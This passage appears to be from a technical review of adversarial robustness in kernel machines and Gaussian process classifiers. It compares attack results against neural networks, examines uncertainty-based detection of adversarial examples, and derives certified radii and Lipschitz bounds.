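On FashionMNIST, all four kernel machines did much better under attack than both networks. Laplacian ridge regression was about as accurate as LeNet on unchanged images, but at 8/255 it classified two thirds of the images correctly, compared with about a quarter for LeNet.

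On KMNIST, both networks were more accurate than all four kernel machines at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The three machines with Laplacian kernels overtook LeNet somewhere between 8/255 and 20/255. The Gaussian support vector machine trailed LeNet at every budget up to 40/255, where both had about 4% accuracy. These results fit Wang's view that kernel machines and neural networks fail in similar ways. The claim that kernel machines are consistently more robust than standardly trained networks therefore does not hold for small budgets on KMNIST.

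The table also shows large differences within each family. At 8/255 on FashionMNIST, LeNet was 27 points ahead of the more accurate WideResNet, and the Laplacian support vector machine was 18 points ahead of the Gaussian one. At the largest budget, most models failed, whatever their type. On KMNIST at 55/255, the Laplacian support vector machine kept 0.9%, Laplacian logistic regression 1.3% and LeNet 0.1%.

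The gaps were widest in some two-class problems. On T-shirts versus bags in FashionMNIST, Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 points ahead of the fully connected network at 20/255.

### Logistic regression and adversarially trained networks

Logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel did not collapse like the other kernel machines. On KMNIST at 40/255, Yadav and colleagues report these robust accuracies:

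| Model | Robust accuracy at 40/255 |
| --- | --- |
| Gaussian logistic regression | 73.4% |
| LeNet, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 16.2% |
| Gaussian ridge regression | 12.5% |

(For the support vector machine they give 16.2% in the text but 3.9% in an appendix. The ranking of the first three models is the same either way.)

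The comparison with the adversarially trained networks is not entirely fair to the networks, because Yadav and colleagues trained them at a budget of 16/255 on KMNIST and attacked them at 40/255. Adversarial training only optimizes a network to withstand perturbations within the training budget, so a network trained at 40/255 might have kept much more than 28%. The l2 comparison on the greyscale datasets is easier to interpret. There, Laplacian ridge regression performed about as well as a fully connected network and a LeNet, both adversarially trained at an l2 budget of 1. It also took about 30 seconds to train on FashionMNIST, compared with 12 minutes for the LeNet and 15 for the fully connected network.

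Logistic regression pays for its robustness with accuracy on unchanged images. On FashionMNIST the Gaussian version reached 87.0%, below LeNet's 90.5% and also below the adversarially trained fully connected network. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often someone attacks. At 8/255, Gaussian logistic regression kept 72.3% and LeNet 26.9%. If an attacker alters a share p of the images at that budget, the overall accuracies are about

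logistic regression: 87.0 − 14.7p
LeNet: 90.5 − 63.7p

and logistic regression comes out ahead once p exceeds about 7%. For Laplacian ridge regression, which gives up only 0.3 points of clean accuracy to LeNet, the threshold is about 0.7%.

Yadav and colleagues also compared models one image at a time. For images that all the models classified correctly (388 from FashionMNIST, 423 from KMNIST and 479 from QMNIST), they estimated the size of the smallest l∞ perturbation that fooled each model, then divided the size for Gaussian logistic regression by the size for each other model. The median ratio was above 1 on all three datasets, even against the adversarially trained networks, and was nearly 2 on KMNIST. The advantage is therefore not limited to a few unusually robust images.

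However, the comparison does not account for logistic regression's lower clean accuracy, because it excludes the 13% of FashionMNIST test images that logistic regression misclassifies before any attack. The ratio is also too high if the attack misses close adversarial examples for logistic regression more often than for networks.

### Length scale, smoothness and ridge penalty

For Laplacian ridge regression, a shorter length scale generally gave higher accuracy under strong attacks and sometimes lower accuracy on unchanged images. For the Gaussian kernel, the effect was less regular and varied with the dataset.

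Earlier work on spam and malware suggests something similar. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) reported that the choice of kernel is crucial to security. Changing the kernel's parameters, or penalising errors on one class more than errors on the other, made the classifiers even harder to evade, and the resulting decision functions enclosed the legitimate data more tightly. This helps a malware detector because an attacker has to make a malicious file resemble legitimate ones, not just move it away from known malware. But a narrower kernel can also cause gradient masking, so either effect could explain why a gradient attack succeeds less often at a short length scale.

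To study smoothness, Yadav and colleagues varied the Matérn parameter ν in ridge regression while holding σ and λ fixed. Smoother kernels had lower robust accuracy on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, and there was no clear pattern on FashionMNIST. They offer no explanation, but the formulas suggest one. Suppose an attacker moves an image from 3σ to 2.5σ away from a training image. The Gaussian similarity rises by a factor of

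exp((3² − 2.5²)/2) ≈ 4.0,

and the Laplacian similarity by exp(0.5) ≈ 1.6. At distances beyond σ, the same small step therefore changes the relative influence of the training images more under the Gaussian kernel. This can only be part of the story, because the two kernels also give the training points different weights.

The ordering of the kernels reverses with logistic loss, at least on KMNIST, so smoothness alone doesn't predict robustness. At 40/255, the Gaussian version kept 73.4% and the Laplacian version 12.5%.

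The ridge penalty mattered little until it was large. Strong penalties raised robust accuracy at larger budgets on the three greyscale datasets but somewhat lowered clean accuracy, and they gave no consistent benefit on SVHN. When λ is much larger than every eigenvalue of K, the solution α = (K + λI)⁻¹y is close to y/λ, so all training points get weights of the same size. The score for a class becomes the total similarity between the input and that class's training images. The classifier no longer bends its boundary to fit individual points, which would explain both the lower accuracy and the greater robustness.

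Regularisation may also contribute to the robustness of logistic regression, perhaps as much as the logistic loss does. Yadav and colleagues tuned its length scale and learning rate, but searched over a ridge penalty only for the other two losses. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to a ridge penalty, and the low clean accuracy of logistic regression would be consistent with a model that had not fully fitted its training data. Comparing the three losses at equal clean accuracy would help to separate the effect of regularisation from that of the loss.

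### Colour photographs and tabular data

On ten-class SVHN, Laplacian ridge regression was about as robust as the fully connected network. The best model there was a recursive feature machine, a kernel machine that learns features.

The CIFAR-10 experiments covered only five two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against frogs and dogs against ships. Kernel machines beat the fully connected networks in four of the five, by up to 4 points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under l2 attacks and more robust under l∞ attacks. The LeNet results contradict the claim in Yadav and colleagues' discussion that kernel machines are consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

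Attacks on tabular data face an extra constraint, because the altered record has to remain possible. An age must stay a whole number, for example, and some combinations of entries cannot occur. The attack that Yadav and colleagues used, CaFA, first derives such rules from the data. It then perturbs a record by following the gradient and finally repairs the result with a constraint solver. After the repair step, robust accuracies in per cent were:

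| Dataset | Budget | Fully connected network | Kernel ridge regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | 0.01 | 42.0 | 31.1 |
| Phishing | 0.075 | 31.5 | 32.2 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.01 | 84.3 | 85.7 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.075 | 64.6 | 85.9 |
| Adult | 0.01 | 64.2 | 51.2 |
| Adult | 0.075 | 60.0 | 40.0 |

Ridge regression had a clear advantage only on Bank Marketing. Yadav and colleagues also count Phishing as a win for kernel machines, but that result comes from the recursive feature machine. On Adult the network was well ahead, although ridge regression was already 12 points behind on unchanged records.

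These numbers are less reliable than the image results. Each accuracy is computed only on the records that remained valid after the attack, so the set of records differs between models and budgets. Before the repair step, ridge regression's accuracy on Bank Marketing rose from 89.5% to 90.5% and then 91.9% as the budget grew, although a larger budget cannot make a classifier more robust on a fixed set of records.

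### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks were designed for neural networks, so their results may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces that gradient attacks can climb. There are two reasons to doubt this.

One is the cross-entropy loss. If f_c is the score for class c, p_c its softmax probability and y the true class, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

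Σ_{c≠y} p_c (∇f_c − ∇f_y).

The attack pushes the input towards all the wrong classes, each weighted by its probability. Networks trained on cross-entropy often have widely spread scores. If the runner-up's score is 7 and the other wrong classes score 0, the runner-up gets about 1,100 times as much weight as any of them, so the attack pushes the input mainly towards the runner-up.

Ridge regression instead fits a score of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Even on the decision boundary, where the top two classes might both score 0.5 and the others 0, the attack gives the runner-up only about 1.6 times as much weight as each of the other wrong classes. The attack then pushes towards all nine wrong classes at once and can miss a nearby boundary with one of them. Multiplying every score by 10 would leave all the predictions unchanged and raise that factor to about 150. The two-class problems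 have only one wrong class, so the attack doesn't have this weakness there, and kernel machines still beat the networks in most of those problems as the budget grew. The weakness therefore cannot account for the whole advantage.

The other reason is that a kernel machine's score can be smooth but too flat to give an attacker a useful direction. This happened with Han and Rubinstein's ten-digit machines with σ = 1, where gradient descent failed on most images. Cross-entropy has the same problem because it depends only on differences between scores, which can also be flat. The search for logistic regression covered length scales from 0.5 to 4, so if the two studies scaled pixels in the same way, the chosen models may fall in the range where this problem occurs.

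Yadav and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA, a black-box method that estimates gradients from random queries. Robust accuracy was higher under SPSA than under PGD for every model except random features with a Laplacian kernel, and they concluded that there was no masking.

The exception was the Laplacian random-feature model on KMNIST at 20/255, which kept 81.1% accuracy under PGD but only 8.6% under SPSA. The slope of a random cosine feature grows with the length of its direction w, so the few features with a very long w can dominate the exact gradient, even though each can change the score by only a bounded amount. SPSA measures the actual change in score between two queries a fixed distance apart, so those features cannot dominate its estimate.

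SPSA helps little when the function is nearly flat. For all budgets of 1/255 or more, Yadav and colleagues changed each pixel by 0.001 per query, so each query was only 0.028 from the current image in l2 distance. A smooth function is almost linear over that distance, so SPSA returns a noisy estimate of the gradient. If the gradient points away from the nearest training image instead of towards the boundary, the SPSA estimate does too.

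Rounding can make SPSA worse than PGD in this situation. When all ten scores are close to zero, the loss is about log 10 ≈ 2.3, and neighbouring single-precision numbers of that size are 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart. With a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, a nearest training point at distance 5 with weight 1 contributes a gradient of length about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The losses at two SPSA queries then typically differ by about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which usually rounds to zero. PGD computes the gradient directly and would still take a step.

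SPSA was also a weak attack in this comparison, which averaged 16 random vectors per gradient estimate, or 32 for logistic regression. If all 784 pixels matter equally, an estimate from 16 vectors has the correct sign for only about 56% of pixels, and one from 32 vectors for about 58%. Against the Gaussian support vector machine on FashionMNIST at 20/255, SPSA left 50.2% accuracy and PGD left 8.3%. Because SPSA missed so many adversarial examples that PGD found, its results can't show that PGD found nearly all that exist.

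Masking probably does not explain the robustness of the support vector machines. PGD reduced both of them to below 1% at 55/255 on FashionMNIST and KMNIST, which it could not have done with useless gradients, though it may still have overstated their accuracy at smaller budgets. Masking is harder to rule out for logistic regression. On FashionMNIST, the Laplacian version kept 33.8% at 32/255, 30.6% at 40/255 and 26.0% at 55/255, while the Laplacian support vector machine fell from 12.7% to 0.3%. Such a plateau could mean that a few classes occupy large regions of the input space, or that the attack stopped making progress. The 73.4% on KMNIST has the same two possible explanations.

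There are stronger tests than AutoPGD with cross-entropy, the only part of the AutoAttack suite that Yadav and colleagues used. The full suite also includes a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores and a random search that uses no gradients. Another test is to build adversarial examples against a machine with a wider kernel and transfer them to the machine being tested. A simpler one is to move an image in a straight line towards the nearest training image of another class and record where the prediction changes. The distance moved is an upper limit on the distance to the boundary for any model, however flat its score.

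Yadav and colleagues published their code, so others could run these tests on the same models, but nobody appears to have independently replicated the results yet. They do not prove a lower bound on the distance from an image to a kernel machine's decision boundary.

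## Attacks on Gaussian process classifiers and the use of their uncertainty

Unlike the kernel machines compared so far, a Gaussian process gives a variance with each prediction, and this variance is high far from the training data. If adversarial examples lay far from the training data, a classifier could catch them by rejecting inputs with high variance. Two research groups tested this idea against attacks in 2017 and 2018. It worked against some crude attacks with large perturbations but mostly failed against small, well-optimised perturbations.

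### Following the mean and the variance

Let m and v be the mean and variance at an input x of the latent value, the number that a Gaussian process classifier squashes into a probability. If the squashing function is Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of class +1 has a closed form:

P(+1 | x) = Φ(m / √(1 + v)).

The predicted probability is above one half exactly when m is positive, whatever the value of v. An attacker who only wants to change the label can therefore ignore v and follow the gradient of m. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) made the same argument in *How Wrong Am I?* to justify two attacks. One applies the fast gradient sign method to m. The other finds the feature with the largest gradient, sets it to an extreme value, and repeats until the label changes.

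An attacker who also wants the wrong label to look confident has to consider v. A probability of 95% requires a latent mean of at least 1.64 if the variance is zero, and 2.33 if it is 1. For Gaussian process regression with a Gaussian kernel, the gradient of the variance is

∇v(x) = −2 Σᵢ bᵢ ∇k(x, xᵢ), with b = (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(X, x).

Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* that the feature-by-feature attack often fails to produce confident mistakes, because setting a pixel to its extreme value often moves the image away from all the training data, where m returns to zero. They instead searched along the chosen pixel's axis for the best value. On images of 0s and 1s, their attack turned some confident predictions into confident mistakes by changing only five pixels.

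### What the variance measures

Two training points are enough to show what a variance threshold can detect. Let p have label +1 and q have label −1, with a distance of one length scale σ between them, a Gaussian kernel and no label noise. Write a and b for the similarities of the input to p and q, and s = e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61 for the similarity of p to q. Then

m = (a − b) / (1 − s)
v = 1 − (a² + b² − 2sab) / (1 − s²).

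Now place an input on the line through p and q, 0.4σ from p on the side of q. Its correct label is +1.

| Position, measured from p towards q | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3σ | 1.34 | 0.050 |
| 0.4σ (original input) | 0.22 | 0.028 |
| 0.5σ (decision boundary) | 0 | 0.030 |
| 0.6σ | −0.22 | 0.028 |
| 1σ (the point q) | −1 | 0 |
| 3σ | −0.32 | 0.97 |
| 5σ | −0.0008 | 1.00 |

A perturbation of 0.2σ towards q changes the label but not the variance. With σ = 5, the perturbation has an l2 length of 1, close to the 0.88 that an l∞ budget of 8/255 allows on a 28 × 28 image. A detector that rejects inputs with a variance above 0.04 accepts this adversarial example but rejects the input at −0.3σ, which the classifier labels correctly.

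The variance measures how well the training inputs cover a region, regardless of where the decision boundary lies. It also changes slowly. Near a single training point, it changes by at most 0.86 per length scale σ, so a perturbation of 0.1σ changes it by less than 0.09.

A variance threshold works better if the classes are far apart. At the midpoint between p and q, the variance is 0.03 when they are σ apart, 0.35 at 2σ and 0.96 at 4σ. An attacker crossing a wide gap therefore passes through a region of high variance. A defender could widen the gap relative to the length scale by choosing a smaller σ, but that also raises the variance of ordinary inputs, so the defender would have to raise the threshold or reject many of them.

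### Detection in practice

Grosse and colleagues trained Gaussian process classifiers with Gaussian kernels on four two-class problems: 3s against 8s and 1s against 9s from MNIST, spam against ordinary email, and malicious against harmless PDF files. They attacked the classifiers with their own gradient methods and with adversarial examples made to fool neural networks and linear support vector machines. Some of these examples came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses numerical optimisation to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. To detect attacks, they recorded the latent means and variances of unchanged test inputs and rejected any input whose values fell outside a 95% interval.

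The table gives percentages. The one-step attack follows the sign of the classifier's own gradient with ε = 0.1. The attacker built the Carlini-Wagner examples on a neural network that imitates a related Gaussian process model, then tried them on the classifier. There are no l2 results for the PDF features, which are binary.

| Problem | Accuracy, unchanged inputs | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, l2 Carlini-Wagner | Unchanged inputs rejected | l2 Carlini-Wagner examples rejected |
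| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3s against 8s | 94.4 | 92.6 | 53.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 1s against 9s | 99.6 | 90.6 | 56.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Spam | 92.7 | 35.2 | 62.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| PDF malware | 99.2 | 98.8 | – | 11.0 | – |

An ordinary neural network attacked in one step with the same ε kept only 1.3% to 32.6% of its accuracy on these problems. Uncertainty also shifted on many attacked inputs. On 1s against 9s, the detector rejected 9% of the one-step examples at ε = 0.1 and all at ε = 0.4. On spam, it rejected 45% at ε = 0.1 and all at ε = 0.2. Few attacks transferred from other models to the Gaussian process. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the methods were mostly robust in three of the four cases.

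Two of those cases are weaker evidence than they seem. About 92.5% of the PDF files are harmless, so a classifier that labelled every file harmless would score about as high. On 3s against 8s, the average size of the classifier's latent value was about 10⁻⁸ on unchanged images, compared with 3.5 on 1s against 9s. (A table caption calls this quantity a variance and the text calls it a mean. A mean fits better, because the quantity falls below 10⁻²⁰ under large perturbations, whereas a variance would rise.) Such small values suggest a very flat function, which can stall or mislead a gradient attack. However, this classifier also kept 93.1% accuracy on one-step adversarial examples from a neural network at ε = 0.1, which supports real robustness.

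The l2 Carlini-Wagner examples did much more damage than the one-step attack on both pairs of digits, but less on spam. The detector caught none of the Carlini-Wagner examples in the table, and rejected fewer of them than of the unchanged inputs. Grosse and colleagues suspected a link between the attack's norm and the Gaussian kernel, which also depends on l2 distance. The two-point example offers a simpler explanation, which is that a short perturbation can stay within the region that the training data cover.

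The size of the damage is harder to interpret because all six models tested on these examples, including the network used to create the examples, scored between 52.6% and 53.4% on 3s against 8s. Models that put nearly every altered image into the same class would score about 50%, so the examples may share some distortion that has little to do with Gaussian processes. Transfer also depended on the source model. The classifier of 1s and 9s kept an accuracy of 99.8% on l2 examples from an ordinary neural network.

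### Attacking confidence and variance together

None of these attacks tried to keep the variance low. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, added that goal. Their attack looks for the shortest perturbation δ that satisfies two conditions:

minimise ‖δ‖₂
subject to confidence in the wrong class at x + δ > 0.95
and uncertainty at x + δ ≤ uncertainty at x.

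The attack was tested on Gaussian process classifiers for spam and for pairs of classes from MNIST and FashionMNIST, with 750 training examples each. It succeeded on every input, although the final confidence was often about 0.948 instead of 0.95. Adding the condition on uncertainty made little difference to the average perturbation per feature, which grew from 0.029 to 0.030 on 3s against 8s and from 0.006 to 0.008 on spam, and stayed at 0.053 on 1s against 9s.

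The two-point example suggests why. A move of just over 0.1σ changes the label, but reaching a latent mean of −1 requires a move of 0.6σ, all the way to q, where the variance is zero. An attacker who wants a confident mistake has to approach training data of the other class, which lowers the variance.

Grosse and colleagues then tried these examples on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights and estimate uncertainty by averaging over it. Many of the examples fooled these networks too, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. By comparison, ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples tended to produce high uncertainty when they caused mistakes. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence. The evidence is direct for the Gaussian process classifier, but for Bayesian networks it consists of histograms of confidence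 and uncertainty, with no figure for how often the examples would pass a given threshold.

### Gaussian processes on top of neural networks

A Gaussian process with a standard kernel classifies photographs poorly. In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) replaced the last layer of a convolutional network with a Gaussian process and trained the whole model together. Because this hybrid learns features, its robustness is weak evidence about fixed kernels, but it does test whether a Gaussian process's uncertainty helps when a network supplies a good representation.

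On MNIST, the hybrid's error grew much more slowly than the ordinary network's under the fast gradient sign method. But examples built on the ordinary network fooled the hybrid more often than examples built from the hybrid's own gradient. This is a sign of gradient masking, because attacks that use a model's own gradient should be more effective than transferred ones. On the transferred examples, the hybrid did about as well as a deeper ordinary network, though its predictions became properly uncertain as the perturbation grew.

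The l2 Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the ordinary MNIST network on all 1,000 images but failed against the hybrid on 381 of them. Where it fooled the hybrid, the perturbation was on average 0.53 longer than for the ordinary network, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the attack failed against the hybrid on 207 of 1,000 images, and the successful perturbations were only 0.07 longer on average, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Bradshaw and colleagues described both CIFAR-10 models as very fragile under the fast gradient sign method.

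Bradshaw and colleagues also warned that they had run the attack with its default settings. It needs the scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. The hybrid has none, so they worked backwards from its probabilities. On MNIST, the hybrid gives 99.9% to the class with the highest latent value and divides the remaining 0.1% among the other nine, then averages over its uncertainty about the latent values. If one class leads by many standard deviations, the average is almost exactly 99.9%, so a small change to the image barely affects it and the attack has almost no gradient to follow. Some of the 381 failures may therefore have happened because the search stalled. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, called such attack studies heuristic and computed formal bounds on the predictions instead.

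### Length scale and the option to decline

A classifier can also decline to answer when the latent mean is zero, which happens far from the training data. Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018), in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, tested this on eight two-class problems, training one classifier with a short length scale and one with a long one on each. They attacked both with adversarial examples made using other models. The short length scale did better against one-step attacks with large perturbations, and the long one did better against optimised attacks such as Carlini-Wagner. Changing the curvature of the decision function therefore changed which attacks worked but did not remove the vulnerability.

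Letting the classifier abstain made no difference at long length scales, because the latent mean was rarely zero. At short length scales, abstaining usually helped or did no harm under attack, but it could greatly reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs. On an Android malware dataset, accuracy fell from 94% to 54.4%.

They also showed why a perfectly cautious classifier is not much use. If it answers only within a fixed distance of a training point, and everything within that distance shares that point's true label, no adversarial example can fool it. But if no input is similar to more than one training point, the kernel matrix is the identity, and the Gaussian process only looks up the nearest stored example. To generalise, it has to combine evidence from several training points and answer in the space between them, where adversarial examples can occur.

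### Work since 2024

New attacks on Gaussian process classifiers appear to have been rare since 2024. The closest recent work, *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples* (Maeshima and Otsuka, 2024), mainly gives an upper bound on an attack's chance of success. To test the bound, Maeshima and Otsuka moved ImageNet photographs a distance of 10 towards the nearest photograph of another class, which was about 90 away on average. Their widest kernel had σ = 5 in the notation used here.

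Their classifier draws a value at random from the predictive distribution and uses its sign as the label, so high variance can cause mistakes even when the mean has the correct sign. Suppose only the original photograph, which is in the training set, is close enough to affect the prediction. After the move, the latent mean is 0.135 and, with a prior variance of 1, the latent variance is 0.98. The random draw then gives the wrong label about 45% of the time. A classifier that used the sign of the mean would still label the photograph correctly, and the high variance would be a reason to reject the input. The test therefore measures what happens when an input moves away from the training data, whereas the 2018 attacks that defeated the variance kept it low.

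## Lipschitz bounds and certified radii for kernel classifiers

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation shorter than some length, the certified radius, changes the prediction. It gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, whereas attacks give only upper bounds. For kernel machines, the simplest certificate follows from the reproducing property in a few lines, and computing it takes only the trained weights and the kernel matrix.

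### The RKHS-norm certificate

The score of a kernel machine is an inner product, f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩. Subtracting the scores of two inputs x and z and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x) − f(z)| = |⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, z)⟩| ≤ ‖f‖ · D(x, z).

D(x, z) is the distance between the two inputs in feature space, where the function k(·, x) represents the input x. Expanding its square gives

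D(x, z)² = k(x, x) + k(z, z) − 2k(x, z).

A binary classifier that predicts the sign of f keeps its prediction at x as long as the score changes by less than |f(x)|. So every z with D(x, z) < |f(x)| / ‖f‖ gets the same prediction as x. With several classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the top score and each of the other scores.

For the Gaussian kernel, D² = 2 − 2 exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the ordinary distance between x and z. Since 1 − e⁻ᵘ is never more than u, this is at most r²/σ², so D ≤ r/σ and

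certified radius = |f(x)| σ / ‖f‖.

A machine with norm 5 and length scale 2 that gives an input a score of 0.8 therefore has a certified radius of 0.8 × 2/5 = 0.32 at that input. On a 28 × 28 image, that covers every l∞ perturbation up to 0.32/28, or about 2.9/255. Because k(x, x) = 1, the score can never exceed the norm, so the formula never gives a radius larger than σ, however far away the boundary is.

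The Laplacian kernel gives a much smaller certified radius. Its feature distance satisfies D² = 2 − 2 exp(−r/σ) ≤ 2r/σ, so for small r, D grows like √r, which is far larger than r. The certified radius is then σ|f(x)|² / (2‖f‖²). With the same norm, score and length scale, it is about 0.026, less than a twelfth of the Gaussian value.

### Kernels without a global Lipschitz constant

A square root has infinite slope at zero, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every function of norm 5 in the Laplacian RKHS. Yet any trained Laplacian machine is Lipschitz. It is a finite sum of terms αᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖/σ), and the slope of each term is at most |αᵢ|/σ, so

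Lip(f) ≤ Σᵢ |αᵢ| / σ.

The two statements are compatible because the norm does not limit the size of the weights. Suppose x and z are 0.0256 apart and σ = 2. Among functions with norm 5, the one that changes most between x and z is a multiple of k(·, x) − k(·, z), with weights of about +31 and −31, and it changes by 0.8. As x and z move closer together, the weights of this worst-case function grow without limit while its norm stays at 5.

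Once the weights are known, the sum of their absolute values gives a second certificate, |f(x)| σ / Σᵢ |αᵢ|. With a score of 0.8 and σ = 2, this exceeds the first certificate, 0.026, if the absolute weights add up to less than about 62. A machine with 1,000 support vectors and an average absolute weight of 0.1 has a sum of 100, which gives 0.016. Both certificates are valid, so one can take the larger.

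A polynomial kernel of degree 2 or more gives a Lipschitz bound only on a bounded set of inputs. For example, under k(x, z) = (x·z)², the function f(x) = x₁² has norm 1, but its slope 2x₁ grows without limit as x₁ grows. For inputs of length at most B and the kernel (x·z)ᵖ, the feature map has Lipschitz constant p Bᵖ⁻¹. With p = 2, this constant is 2 for images scaled to length 1 and 56 for raw 28 × 28 images, whose length can reach 28.

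The bounded set also has to contain the perturbed images, which may be longer than the originals. For an image of length 1 with a score of 0.8, and a degree-2 machine of norm 5, the radius r satisfies r = 0.8 / (5 × 2(1 + r)), so r is about 0.074.

### Exact constants

Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, studied kernels that are averages over random features and worked out exactly which of their feature maps are Lipschitz, and with what constant. If the kernel depends only on x − z and k(x, x) = 1, the constant is the largest standard deviation of the random direction w along any axis. If w has no finite variance, the constant is infinite. The Laplacian kernel's feature map is not Lipschitz because its w follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance. The table applies these results to the example above, with norm 5, score 0.8 and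 σ = 2.

| Kernel | Lipschitz constant of the feature map | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 1/σ | 0.32 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 1.29/σ | 0.25 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 1.73/σ | 0.18 |
| Laplacian (ν = 1/2) | infinite | 0.026, from the square-root bound |

For a Matérn kernel, the Lipschitz constant of the feature map is √(ν/(ν − 1))/σ if ν > 1, and infinite otherwise. For an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, in which only the output layer is trained, it is γ/√2, where γ is the standard deviation of the random weights. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers, the usual method, gives γ, so using the exact constant makes every certified radius about 41% larger.

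These constants are exact for the feature map, so no smaller constant works for every function of a given norm. A particular trained machine may be much flatter than the steepest function with the same norm.

It's an open question whether the Lipschitz constant of a finite random-feature map converges to the exact constant as the number of features grows. In simulations on the interval from −1 to 1, with 3,000 random draws for each number of features, Reverdi and colleagues found that the gap shrank towards zero for Gaussian, Matérn and ReLU features. For Laplacian features, the exact constant is infinite.

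### Bounding the gradient near one input

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, bounded the slope only in a ball around the input, instead of relying on a global constant. Let c be the predicted class and j a rival, and let Gⱼ(R) be the largest length of ∇f_c − ∇f_j within distance R of x. Integrating the gradient along the line from x to x + δ shows that class j cannot overtake class c as long as ‖δ‖ is below both R and (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / Gⱼ(R). The certified radius is therefore

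max over R of min{ R, minⱼ (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / Gⱼ(R) }.

A larger ball allows longer perturbations but may contain steeper places, so one searches for the R that gives the largest certified radius. The result is exact for linear classifiers. It uses differences between scores because adding the same function to every score can make each one steeper without changing any prediction.

For a Gaussian kernel machine, the squared length of the gradient is a double sum over pairs of training points, and its maximum over a ball has no simple formula. Hein and Andriushchenko bounded each pair's term separately by its maximum over the ball. Since the terms don't all reach their maxima at the same point, the total is too large, and they called the bound "not very tight". The bound was also slow to compute, so on MNIST they evaluated it only for the best setting of each method.

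They trained three Gaussian kernel classifiers with cross-entropy loss. One had no penalty, one had the usual RKHS-norm penalty, and one had their own "Cross-Lipschitz" penalty, which is the average squared difference between the gradients of the class scores at the training points. Hein and Andriushchenko report these average l2 distances:

| Penalty | Test error | Average certified radius | Average distance at which their attack succeeded |
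| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.23% | 0.037 | 2.39 |
| RKHS norm | 1.48% | 0.058 | 1.91 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 0.045 | 3.12 |

The attack distances are between 33 and 69 times the certified radii, so the true distances could lie almost anywhere in between. The classifiers also rank differently in the two columns, with the RKHS-norm penalty giving the largest certified radius but the smallest attack distance. Hein and Andriushchenko perturbed MNIST digits until the classifier's prediction changed. They judged that the new label usually made sense when the classifier was a kernel machine, whereas the digits that fooled their networks mostly still looked like the original class. That suggests the attack distances are closer to the true distances than the certified radii are, though a better attack might have found closer examples.

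Local bounds helped more on networks with one hidden layer, where they gave certified radii up to eight times as large as those from a global constant.

### Enforcing a Lipschitz bound during training

Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, constrained the Lipschitz constant during training. They aimed to control the slope independently of the RKHS norm while keeping the optimisation problem convex.

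Enforcing a Lipschitz bound by limiting the gradient's length at random inputs can require a number of inputs that grows exponentially with the number of pixels, d. Cranko and colleagues instead used the fact that, for a Gaussian kernel, the partial derivatives ∂₁f, …, ∂_d f belong to the RKHS. Their inner products ⟨∂ᵢf, ∂ⱼf⟩ form a d × d matrix, and the square root of its largest eigenvalue is an upper bound on the gradient's length at every input. Keeping that eigenvalue below L² is a convex constraint on the weights. Because a Gaussian kernel is a product of one factor per pixel, they could approximate the matrix one pixel at a time, with a sample size that hardly depends on d.

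Cranko and colleagues report that this bound is much tighter than the RKHS-norm bound, based on 100 random kernel machines, each centred on 100 MNIST images. That comparison is doubtful for the Gaussian kernel. If u is a direction perpendicular to all the differences between the centres, the derivative of f along u has RKHS norm ‖f‖/σ. Such directions always exist with 100 centres and 784 pixels, so the eigenvalue bound is at least ‖f‖/σ, which is the simple bound derived above. The reported gain may come from the constant in the RKHS-norm bound, which they took to be the larger of 1/σ and 1. This is too pessimistic when σ is greater than 1, and they set σ to the median distance between images.

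The final experiments used a procedure that needed less computation. During training, a local optimiser searched for the input with the steepest gradient, and the training algorithm added a constraint there. The optimiser can miss the steepest input, so the Lipschitz constant is not guaranteed to be below L. The constraint was also loose. Even if the bound of L = 100 holds, an image whose top score leads by 1 is guaranteed safe only against perturbations up to about 0.007, while the l2 attacks allowed perturbations of 1 to 6.

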